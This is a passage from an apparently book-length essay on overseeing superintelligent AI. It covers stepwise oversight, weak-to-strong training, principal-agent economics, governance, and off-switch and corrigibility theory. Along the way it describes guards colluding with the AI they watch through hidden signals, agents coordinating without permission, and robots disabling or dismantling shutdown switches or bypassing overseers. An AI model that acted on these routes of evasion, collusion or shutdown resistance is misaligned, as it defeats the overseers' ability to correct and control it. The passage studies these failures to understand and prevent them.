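
Engels and colleagues then asked how many steps an overseer should take. Suppose that general ability helps both sides equally, with α = 1, and that an overseer's rating is A points higher than that of an agent with the same general ability. She has to cross a total gap of D points in n equal steps. By the Elo formula, her chance of completing every step is

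P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n.

More steps make each one easier but add more chances to fail. The table below applies the formula to three cases.

| Total gap | Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% |

Extra steps can help a lot, especially across a large gap, if the game gives the overseer an advantage over an equally capable agent. Without that advantage, they only make things worse. Engels and colleagues prove that the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points, when her advantage is very large.

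These figures are rough, partly because the researchers ran only single steps and calculated the rest. They also instructed ordinary models to behave badly, and the faults these models hid in programs were often obvious to people.

I think the more basic problem is that once an overseer wins a game, the formula treats the system she oversaw as the trusted overseer for the next step. Catching a system in a lie does not make it honest, so its developers would still have to change it and then find out whether the change had worked.

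Developers would also have to repeat the exercise for every new generation of systems. Engels and colleagues calculate that if the chance of losing control is p each time, the chance of still having control falls to one half after ln(½)/ln(1 − p) repetitions. That is about 69 generations for a 1% risk and fewer than seven for a 10% risk.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In iterated amplification, the teacher is always slightly ahead of the student. Other researchers have studied what happens when the teacher is less capable than the student. They train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, mistakes included, and check whether the student does better than its teacher. If it does, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization. This would be very useful to human overseers, who will be weak teachers for a superintelligence.

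The usual measure is the performance gap recovered. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of a test right and the student gets 72%, while the same strong model trained on correct labels would have got 80%. Correct labels would have added 20 points and the teacher's labels added 12, so the performance gap recovered is

(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6.

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the student performs as well as it would have if the teacher had made no mistakes.

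A student can learn the right answers from a teacher whose labels are sometimes wrong, if the mistakes are random. Suppose a teacher sorts emails into urgent and not urgent, and is right 60% of the time, with random mistakes. Given 101 similar urgent emails, there is about a 98% chance that it will label more than half of them urgent. A student looking for one rule that covers them all will probably find the right one. But if the teacher labels every email in capital letters urgent, its mistakes follow a rule too, and the student will learn that rule.

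In 2024, Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved a version of this for models that predict numbers. Suppose the teacher's average squared error is 10. The student fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can, but its predictions still differ from them by an average squared distance of 4. The student's average squared error is then at most 10 − 4 = 6. The theorem assumes that the student could learn the true rule, and that any weighted average of two rules it could learn is also a rule it could learn.

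According to this theorem, the guaranteed improvement comes entirely from the student's failure to copy its teacher. That is worrying for superintelligence, the case that matters most, because a superintelligent student would understand people well enough to copy their mistakes very accurately. It might learn to predict what its overseer would say instead of what is true. The two differ only where the overseer is wrong, and in those cases training on her labels rewards the student for repeating her mistakes.

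This line of research began in 2023, when a team at OpenAI trained GPT-4, then the company's best model, on labels from a model about as capable as the four-year-old GPT-2. With a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 did nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, a model between the two in ability. It recovered much less of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own full ability when it had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what overseers do.

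A better teacher can improve the results. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained several weak models one after another and combined their outputs one word or word fragment at a time. Training on the combined labels improved the strong student, both on questions similar to its training questions and on less familiar ones. As with voting, this should help most when the weak models make different mistakes.

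Researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered only because they already know the correct answers, which nobody will have for work beyond human ability. The score is also an average, so a student model could recover 95% of the gap and still be wrong about the few plans that would do great harm.

### Who checks the checkers?

All these methods use machines to judge other machines, which raises the question of who checks the judging machines. If every checker needs a more capable checker, the series never ends, as in the tower of AI supervisors, where the last supervisor is always uncertified.

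The reply to the objection that every checker needs its own checker is that the chain starts with people. They check the first system, and each system then checks a slightly more capable one. But people's confidence in the tenth system depends on every earlier check, and they have little way of confirming the result directly.

The engineer can at least test the overseeing system by planting 50 faulty proposals among the real ones and seeing whether it flags them. If it would miss 6% of such faults, its chance of catching all 50 is only about 5%, so a perfect score is good evidence that it misses less than 6%. But she can plant only the kinds of fault she can think of, and current models can often tell when they are being tested.

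The conference that produced the *Singapore Consensus* met again in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. They described the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core gap in the research. They thought developers were making the problem worse by increasingly using AI in their own research, including for safety testing and oversight, so much that people may struggle to understand the oversight system itself. They also cautioned that better oversight methods don't always make the world safer, because a company could use them to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

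Developers might also want machines to research how to oversee the next generation. This is most promising where people can score the results. For example, automated researchers could look for training methods that raise the performance gap recovered on questions with known answers, and people could check the score without following every idea behind the methods. They would still have to make sure that the machines hadn't raised the score by cheating.

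Many of the most important questions have no such score. Nobody can yet test whether a method that works on today's models would also work on a superintelligence, so people would have to judge the machines' arguments. This resembles the circularity in Good's proviso, where the makers rely on a machine's advice about how to control it. A chain of increasingly capable systems reduces the circularity, because the first advice comes from systems weak enough for people to check. It is much less certain that people will still be able to check the advice when they need it most.

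### Helpers that could join the agent

Another objection is that capable helpers might collude with the machine they are guarding. Suppose only superintelligent agents can stop a superintelligence from taking control. If an overseer uses such agents as guards, the guards and the superintelligence could take control together, and nobody else would be strong enough to stop them. Adding more such guards would not help if they could all coordinate.

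This doesn't prove that they would want to. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated without permission, so this is already a practical concern. Those agents were trying to get through the same kind of test, so they had something to gain by working together. Guards whose job is to report one another might behave differently.

The objection is weakest if the guards don't need to be as capable as the agent. Slightly less capable guards could outnumber it, control its surroundings and confront it with fake situations, while the agent would have no chance to practise against them. Some guards could have uneven abilities, for example being brilliant at finding flaws in software but poor at making plans. Others might have no aims at all and only estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Such a system seems unlikely to join a conspiracy, though its makers would have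 to be sure that it had no aims.

Overseers can also make coordination difficult. They could use guards from several developers and reword every message between systems to remove hidden signals. They could also plant harmful proposals to see which guards let them through. If nine out of ten harmful proposals are plants, a guard has a 90% chance of being caught the first time it approves a harmful proposal.

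That figure assumes that the guard can't tell planted proposals from real ones. A superintelligence might word its own proposal in a way that another advanced system would recognise but people would not notice. Two systems that think alike might not need a signal, because each could work out what the other would do. To block these possibilities, people would need help from something better than they are at spotting them, which is the same problem the guards were meant to solve.

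Measures against collusion are therefore most convincing for guards that are only somewhat more capable than people. To oversee a superintelligence, an overseer would need honest guards that are nearly as capable as it is, and could get them only if the earlier steps in the chain had preserved honesty.

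## Delegating to a more capable agent: economics and political theory

An overseer who can't be sure that her helpers are honest could try to give them incentives to be honest. People do this when they depend on someone who knows more than they do, such as a lawyer or a fund manager. Economists have worked out much of the theory, and they call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Bostrom borrowed these terms for the control problem, in which the overseer is the principal.

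### Paying for results

One of the two difficulties a principal usually faces is hidden information, which is anything relevant that only the agent knows. For instance, a roof repair may cost a builder €2,000 or €4,000. A homeowner who can't tell which, and who must have the roof repaired, has to offer €4,000. A builder with low costs then earns €2,000 more than the least he would have accepted. Economists call this surplus a rent.

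Hidden action is anything the agent does that the principal can't observe. Suppose the owner of a vineyard hires a specialist to treat a disease in her vines. She can't tell careful treatment from careless, but she will see whether the crop survives. A surviving crop is worth €100,000. Careful treatment costs the specialist €10,000 and saves the crop 80% of the time, while careless treatment costs him nothing and saves it 40% of the time.

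Let s be his pay in thousands of euros if the crop survives, and f his pay if it doesn't. The contract has to satisfy two constraints:

- The participation constraint: he must expect to do at least as well by taking the job as by refusing it. If he has nothing better to do, this means 0.8s + 0.2f − 10 ≥ 0.
- The incentive constraint: he must expect to do at least as well from careful work as from careless work. This means 0.8s + 0.2f − 10 ≥ 0.4s + 0.6f, which simplifies to s − f ≥ 25.

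If his pay can't fall below zero, the cheapest such contract gives him €25,000 if the crop survives and nothing otherwise. He expects to receive 0.8 × €25,000 = €20,000, which leaves him a rent of €10,000 after his costs. She expects €80,000 − €20,000 = €60,000. The contract gets her careful work without her having to learn anything about vines, whereas with a fixed wage he would work carelessly and she would expect at most €40,000.

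He earns this rent only because he doesn't have to pay for failure. If he did, she could offer him 15 for success and charge him 10 for failure, which would just cover his costs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes another remedy, selling the project to the agent. The specialist could buy the coming crop for €70,000 in advance. He would expect to break even if he worked carefully and to lose €30,000 if he didn't, and she would do as well as if she had watched him all season. But he must have the money and be willing to bear the risk.

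### What breaks the contract

The vineyard contract works because a surviving crop is nearly all the owner wants. Suppose the specialist also knows of a harsh chemical that costs him only €2,000 and saves the crop as often as careful treatment does. It also does €50,000 of damage to the soil, which will not show for ten years. He now expects 20 − 2 = 18 from the chemical and 10 from careful treatment. If he uses the chemical, the owner expects 80 − 20 − 50 = 10, less than the 40 she could have had by offering no bonus and accepting careless work. A bigger bonus wouldn't help, because it would reward both methods equally.

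Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proved in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for other parts that compete for the agent's attention, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. They were thinking partly of proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

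Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that restrictions can replace incentives. An employer can let a salesperson on commission do some private business during working hours, because the commission still motivates her to do her job, but should be stricter with a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. The vineyard's owner could likewise forbid the chemical, but only if she knew it existed.

A contract that named the right action for every situation would avoid such problems, but people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday, for $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the order leaves out both exceptions. They argue that reward functions, the formulas developers use to score an AI system's behaviour in training, are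 incomplete in the same way. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

Contracts between people can have gaps because courts and customs fill them. If a contract doesn't mention hurricanes, a judge can ask what the parties would have agreed about one, and most farmers would know the answer without a judge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building AI systems that fill in missing terms as people do. A very capable agent would probably be good at this, but knowing the implied terms doesn't give it a reason to respect them. People often have a reason because courts, customers or neighbours will penalise them if they don't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that a machine that expects its makers to rewrite its rewards may withhold information from them to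 keep its current rewards.

Penalties only work on an agent that can't escape them. The specialist's contract paid him 15 for success and charged him 10 for failure. If he can leave the country without paying the charge, he expects 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 from careful treatment and 0.4 × 15 = 6 from careless treatment, so he stops being careful. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) raises a similar problem with proposals to make machines legal persons. Ordering a self-driving car to pay for the damage it causes would be "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. An overseer could withhold something a machine needs, such as computing power, but this deters only a machine that can't get it elsewhere.

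### Are more intelligent agents worse agents?

In 2019 Paul Christiano described a future in which machines become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints to the police. People gradually lose influence, and systems that seek influence for themselves may eventually take control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario did not fit what economists know about agents.

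Hanson thinks it plausible that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to the value they produce. If machines doubled what we get from some activity, we might also lose twice as much to their failings, but we would still be better off. He adds that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents those agents earn are still modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off with a more capable agent. He thinks anyone who expects machines to be radically different should have to argue for it.

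History has examples on both sides. Cardinal Mazarin governed France while Louis XIV was young and left him a strong throne. He also amassed one of the largest private fortunes in the country, the kind of rent Hanson would expect. But when Edward V became king of England in 1483, at the age of twelve, his uncle Richard became his protector and took the throne within three months, because nobody was in a position to stop him. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can restrain machines.

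Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it required only ordinary ones. The harm in his scenario comes later, when machines use the wealth and influence they have accumulated. Economists' models don't cover what agents do with their earnings. If a worker spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, an economist wouldn't count the employer's loss as a rent.

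Carlier and Davidson's other answer is that few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers with such a principal. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

In the vineyard example, when there were only two treatments, the specialist already made the best choice for himself, so a more intelligent specialist would have done the same. The owner's trouble came from a third treatment she had never heard of. Economists mostly represent intelligence as choosing perfectly from a known list, while the control problem is about agents that find actions nobody had put on the list. The modest rents in economists' models are therefore weak evidence about such agents.

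Carlier and Davidson doubted that we would learn much from adding this kind of ignorance to the models. The economists they consulted thought that the conclusions follow almost immediately from what the modeller assumes the principal doesn't know. Hanson answered in the comments that supply and demand is just as simple and still useful. He also said that real principals are ignorant of many things, so anyone who thinks machines would exploit ignorance on a different scale has to explain why. Carlier and Davidson granted that a break with past experience counts against the scenario, but replied that it follows fairly naturally if a massive intelligence gap opens suddenly. We can't use contract theory to predict whether such a gap will open suddenly.

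Carlier and Davidson think that economists could usefully estimate how large machines' rents would be. Rents tend to rise with the complexity of the task and fall with competition, which may be fierce among agents that anyone can copy. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a 2026 position paper, applies the same framework to agents built from language models. It treats these agents' secret pursuit of their own goals as a source of agency loss, the gap between what a principal wanted and what she got.

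### Options the principal has never heard of

Economists call ignorance of possible actions or events "unawareness". In most of their models, the agent is the unaware party. In Auster (2013) and in *Incentives for Unaware Agents* by von Thadden and Zhao (2012), for example, the principal decides how much to tell an agent who knows less than she does. In *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, Zhao (2008) allows either party to be unaware, so either may be surprised after signing the contract.

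Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, showed that a principal who knows only some of the agent's options can protect herself by paying him a fixed share of the output. Suppose his share is a third, and she knows of one method that would bring him an expected 400 after his costs. He will choose an unknown method only if it brings him at least as much. She receives twice what he is paid, so she can expect at least 800 whatever he does. Carroll proved that the best guarantee available to her always comes from a contract of this form. A bonus for reaching a target, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to find an easy way of only just reaching it.

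This guarantee would be useful to an overseer because it holds however clever the agent is, but Carroll's model assumes that the principal can observe the output and that it never falls below zero. Suppose the agent finds a gamble that is equally likely to gain 3,000 or lose 10,000, and his pay can't be negative. He expects 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so he takes the gamble. The principal expects 0.5 × 2,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −4,000, so a contract that protects her against low output doesn't protect her against an agent who can do great harm.

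*Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2023) models a principal who doesn't pay the agent and only decides what he may do. If she knows all his options, she can list either the permitted actions or the forbidden ones with the same result. If she doesn't, a list of forbidden actions leaves him free to do anything she hasn't thought of, and he has no reason to tell her about it. A list of permitted actions is safer and gives him a reason to tell her about options he would like to use.

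He may not tell her about all of them, though. Suppose a hospital's buyer always wants to spend €20,000 more on a scanner than the director thinks right. His preferred price depends on the patients' needs, which only he knows, and is equally likely to be anywhere from €100,000 to €200,000. Suppose also that, for each of them, a purchase twice as far from their own ideal price is four times as bad. By Auster and Pavoni's formulas, a director who knew every model on the market would let him spend up to €160,000. If she doesn't know the models priced between about €143,000 and €177,000, he does best to keep quiet about them. She then allows the €177,000 model, because the alternative is a limit of about €143,000, which would be much too low when needs are great.

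Auster and Pavoni found signs of this in a survey of about 1,400 Italian investors. Those who knew less about finance reported menus with fewer products and perceived those products as more extreme. Auster and Pavoni's remedy is a clause that lets the agent propose new actions later, which he may take only if the principal agrees. They prove that under certain conditions adding this clause always benefits her. The engineer at the power company has this kind of arrangement when she approves the system's proposals one by one. But the model assumes that a principal fully understands an option as soon as the agent reveals it, and the engineer couldn't understand the substation proposal even after reading it.

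### A legislature and its central bank

Legislatures regularly hand power to people who know more than they do. Few members of a parliament could set interest rates well, and elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, so many countries leave the decision to an independent central bank. The legislature keeps control because it can do four things:

- Monitor the bank, which publishes the minutes of its meetings and has an inflation target that anyone can compare with the official price figures.
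- Contest its decisions, by making its governor testify before members who have economists on their own staff.
- Sanction its leaders, by replacing them when their terms end.
- Revoke or change its mandate.

Legislators don't need to be as good at monetary policy as the central bank for this to work. When American inflation passed 9% in 2022, any senator could see that the Federal Reserve had missed its 2% target, though economists still disagree about how much of that was the Fed's fault. The arrangement also relies on central bankers being unable to fake consumer prices or stay in power after losing their jobs.

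### Why the checks might fail together

Rost (2026) argues in an April preprint, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, that such arrangements depend on an assumption political theorists have never needed to state. Rost calls it cognitive comparability, a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. To test it, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can suspend or replace it, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost finds that it could not meet four of six requirements, however people built it.

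| Requirement | What it means | Rost's verdict under a radical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and face consequences | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
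| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system fails | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Subsidiarity fails because the system would do almost everything better than the bodies below it. Legislatures might keep giving it new tasks, each time by a proper vote, until they had little left to decide. Resilience fails because so much would depend on one system. Rost suggests having several systems check each other, which would help only if they didn't collude.

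The failure of legitimacy depends on the difference between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that people cannot understand. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The company that made COMPAS kept its workings secret, but anyone shown the formula could have followed it. Citizens might see every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still be unable to follow it.

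The checks on a central bank are largely independent. A bank that publishes too little still has to answer questions in parliament, and its governor can still lose the job. But Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to evaluate the agent themselves. If they can't, all three checks fail together.

One objection is that the result is circular, because an agent defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail requirements taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results when judged by the same requirements. That shows that the requirements can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could have met them.

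The example of the central bank also suggests that Rost's assumption is stronger than it needs to be. Legislators control the bank mainly by judging its results, so they need a way to do that, whether or not they could follow the bank's reasoning. Rost accepts that restricting the agent to areas where people can assess outcomes might make it easier to justify, but warns that a superintelligence could influence the very figures people use to judge it. This worry is serious for economic policy, but less so for something like a new vaccine, if people who don't depend on the system run the trials.

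### Experts, bosses and kind masters

Even if people could make such an arrangement work, the more capable party wouldn't thereby have a right to decide. The American philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that her patient would live longer without cigarettes, but that doesn't entitle her to take them from his house. A superintelligence that made better policy than any parliament would likewise need some other justification for ruling. Estlund's point gives people a reason to keep control even when they lose something by it, but not a method for keeping it.

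The Wisconsin court separated the expert's role from the boss's by ruling that judges could use the program to inform a sentence but not to determine it. This works as long as judges can reach their own view of a case. The engineer at the power company can't independently evaluate the system's proposals.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. People are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, an aligned superintelligence that nobody could overrule would dominate everyone, however well it treated them. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution responsible, but as Rost points out, no reform would remove the gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence.

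The comparison with a master may not be exact. Depending on a kind master is bad partly because he might change his mind. If makers could build a machine that would never want to interfere with people, it would less clearly have power over them in Pettit's sense. But, as with Hinton's maternal instincts, the makers would have to get its aims right the first time.

### Is the problem political?

In "The Problem of Superintelligence: Political, Not Technological" (2019), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued that most writers on superintelligence are wrong to ask how to control what it will do. He thought this approach relied on doubtful assumptions about how intelligent agents behave and might bring about the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. He believed the problem would more likely be how to live in peace with other intelligent agents. This view has some appeal, because people with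 very different aims often live together without controlling one another.

David Hume gave a reason for doubt in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us that were so much weaker than people in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought compassion would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, because rules of justice exist between parties that can be useful or dangerous to each other. In the future Totschnig describes, people might be the weaker creatures. Their treatment would then depend on how much the superintelligence cared about them, and making sure it cared would again be a technological problem. Rost similarly concedes that the question of how to govern with a superintelligence is moot if nobody has solved alignment at that level of ability.

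Like Hanson's case for shared institutions, Totschnig's approach is more promising while people and machines have roughly equal power, because people could then offer machines things that serve their goals and penalize them for breaking an agreement.

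## Agents that accept correction

An overseer can't penalise an agent that can escape the penalty, so with a much more capable agent she may have to rely on its willingness to be corrected. Some researchers therefore ask how to design an agent that leaves its off switch alone, instead of trying to outwit it. In Ashby's terms, the overseer already has an "off" column that ends every plan the same way, and she needs an agent with no reason to remove it.

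*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to give an agent no reason to resist correction. Its makers can leave it uncertain about what people want, so that it values their corrections; make it indifferent to shutdown; or build it to act as if it will never be shut down. Some ordinary learning programs already act this last way, because they rate each action as though they will always be free to act optimally afterward. But an agent that understands its situation well would presumably notice that it could be shut down, so most of the theory concerns uncertainty and indifference.

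### Uncertainty about what people want

Stuart Russell thinks engineers went wrong by giving machines fixed objectives, as in his example of a coffee-fetching robot. He proposes three principles instead, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

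Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tested this idea with a small model. A robot aims to do what is best for a human, but it is considering an action whose value to her it doesn't know. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

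| What the robot does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for an overseer who is always right | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The robot does best to wait for the human's decision, even though it thinks the action is probably good. If the human allows the action, it must be good, and if she switches the robot off, the robot has avoided a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot that shares the human's interests never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Economists have a similar theorem that free information never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average.

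This works only if the switch carries information about the action's value. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, regardless of that value, waiting would yield 1 on average, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting yields

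0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which yields 2, only if her error rate e is below 0.4. If she is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, so the robot defers to her. At 50%, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot bypasses her.

Now suppose the robot knows the action's value. It acts when the action is good and switches itself off when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 without her help. Waiting still yields 6 − 10e, so the robot does worse by deferring if she makes any mistakes.

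Most real cases lie in between. In this game, the robot gains by deferring only if the overseer is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 60% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. As an agent becomes more intelligent, its guesses improve, but its plans also become more complicated, and its overseer probably judges them less accurately. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the intelligence gap grows and the overseer needs it more.

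Refusing to defer isn't always a malfunction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car already has the right destination and the toddler can't tell whether it is driving badly. The worry is that a superintelligence might see all of us as toddlers, and might be right to for many decisions.

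They also considered a human who is less likely to err when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, she wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 27% of the time, but an action worth 50 less than 1% of the time. This describes someone who understands the stakes. It suits the engineer at the power company less well, since she might misjudge the most important proposals most often, because they are the hardest to follow. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this formula and solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have.

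Designers could try to keep an agent deferential by making it less confident than its evidence warrants, but an underconfident agent makes worse use of what it knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss increases as the agent gets more actions to choose from. Waiting can also reduce the payoff. If it does so by more than 4 in the example, the robot acts at once even when its overseer is always right. An agent with ten minutes to prevent a blackout may be in this position.

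### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. It could read her letters and study her past decisions. If it learned the action's value this way, it would get the full 6 without asking her.

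Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a more general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers in order to learn has no reason to keep deferring once it has learned all it can, even if it is still uncertain. Suppose the robot has studied its overseer until it can predict her every answer. It still thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good, and it knows she will press the switch. It would learn nothing new from her pressing it, so it compares an expected value of 2 for acting with 0 for waiting, and acts. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to make the robot defer, because her decision must also depend on something the robot doesn't know.

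People disagree about whether this is a fault. If the robot has learned what she wants, overruling her mistakes serves her better than obeying them, and the car is right to ignore the toddler. But she can't tell whether it has learned her preferences or is confident but wrong about them. An off switch is mainly useful in the second case, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### When the agent's model is wrong

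*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this case. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory of machines that learn people's preferences while helping them. Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky action's value, and she advises the robot. In a tenth of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so these robots treat the risky action as worth either 2 or 54.

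A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she advises, because it looks better than 1 either way. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and the action is really worth −50. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The robot treats the human's order to stop as evidence about whether carrying on is worth 2 or 54, and it prefers to carry on in both cases. It is uncertain, as Russell recommends, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the actual error.

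Carey then supposes that the makers hard-code obedience, so that a shutdown order always takes effect. The human can then advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. Robots that work properly earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But if robots can take a route where the order never reaches them, the faulty ones will take it, and the average is negative again.

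Carey argues that makers cannot rely on giving the agent a broader range of possibilities to consider, because it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and nobody can compute with so many possibilities. Makers would have to use approximations, which could also contain errors. He would rather depend on one small module that people can verify than on a whole model of human values.

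### What each side knows

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

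| Her computer | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. She and the assistant do better if it runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant can have a reason to act without asking her even if it shares her interests exactly and she never reasons badly.

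Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer to a human without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. A superintelligence with access to its overseer's records and instruments would be close to the second case.

Giving the overseer more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In another version of the example, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask about everything, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, it does best to run one kind of code without asking, for an average payoff of about 1.33. Better information lets the two of them divide the decisions more efficiently, which may leave her with fewer to make. Letting the assistant send her one more message can likewise turn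 an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does.

If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can once again always defer to her without loss. But more communication would not help the engineer at the power company, who can't follow the reasons she is already given.

*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent that is learning people's preferences shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the agent knows what the human has observed. The agent shuts down because it can predict a justified request. The conditions don't guarantee that it will shut down if a request seems unjustified to it.

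### Corrigibility as a separate target

All these arguments try to derive deference from the aim of helping people. The alternative is to make corrigibility a design target of its own, so that an agent accepts correction even if it has the wrong aims. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out what this would require. A corrigible agent should

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
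- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as the shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes, including in any new agents it builds.

An agent could meet the first requirement and fail the rest. It might obey its shutdown button but lie about what it was doing or build a successor that has no button.

Armstrong had earlier proposed a method called utility indifference. Suppose a robot expects to get 100 points for continuing to work. Its makers add a rule that gives it 100 points if they shut it down, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown. The makers don't have to describe what people want, since they match the reward for shutdown to the points the robot expected from working.

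But a tiny gain is enough to end this indifference. Carey points out that a robot might find a use for the button's parts. If dismantling the button brought it 0.01 points, the robot would choose 100.01 points over 100 and dismantle it. The robot also has no reason to repair a broken button or put one in the machines it builds. Its makers could tell it to obey the human whenever it is indifferent, but it is designed to be always indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, so it would leave every such decision to her. She would then lose the benefit of an agent that can act on its own.

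Rewarding the robot more for being shut down than for working doesn't help either, because it would then have an incentive to get itself shut down. It might press the button itself or frighten people into pressing it.

### Thornley's theorems

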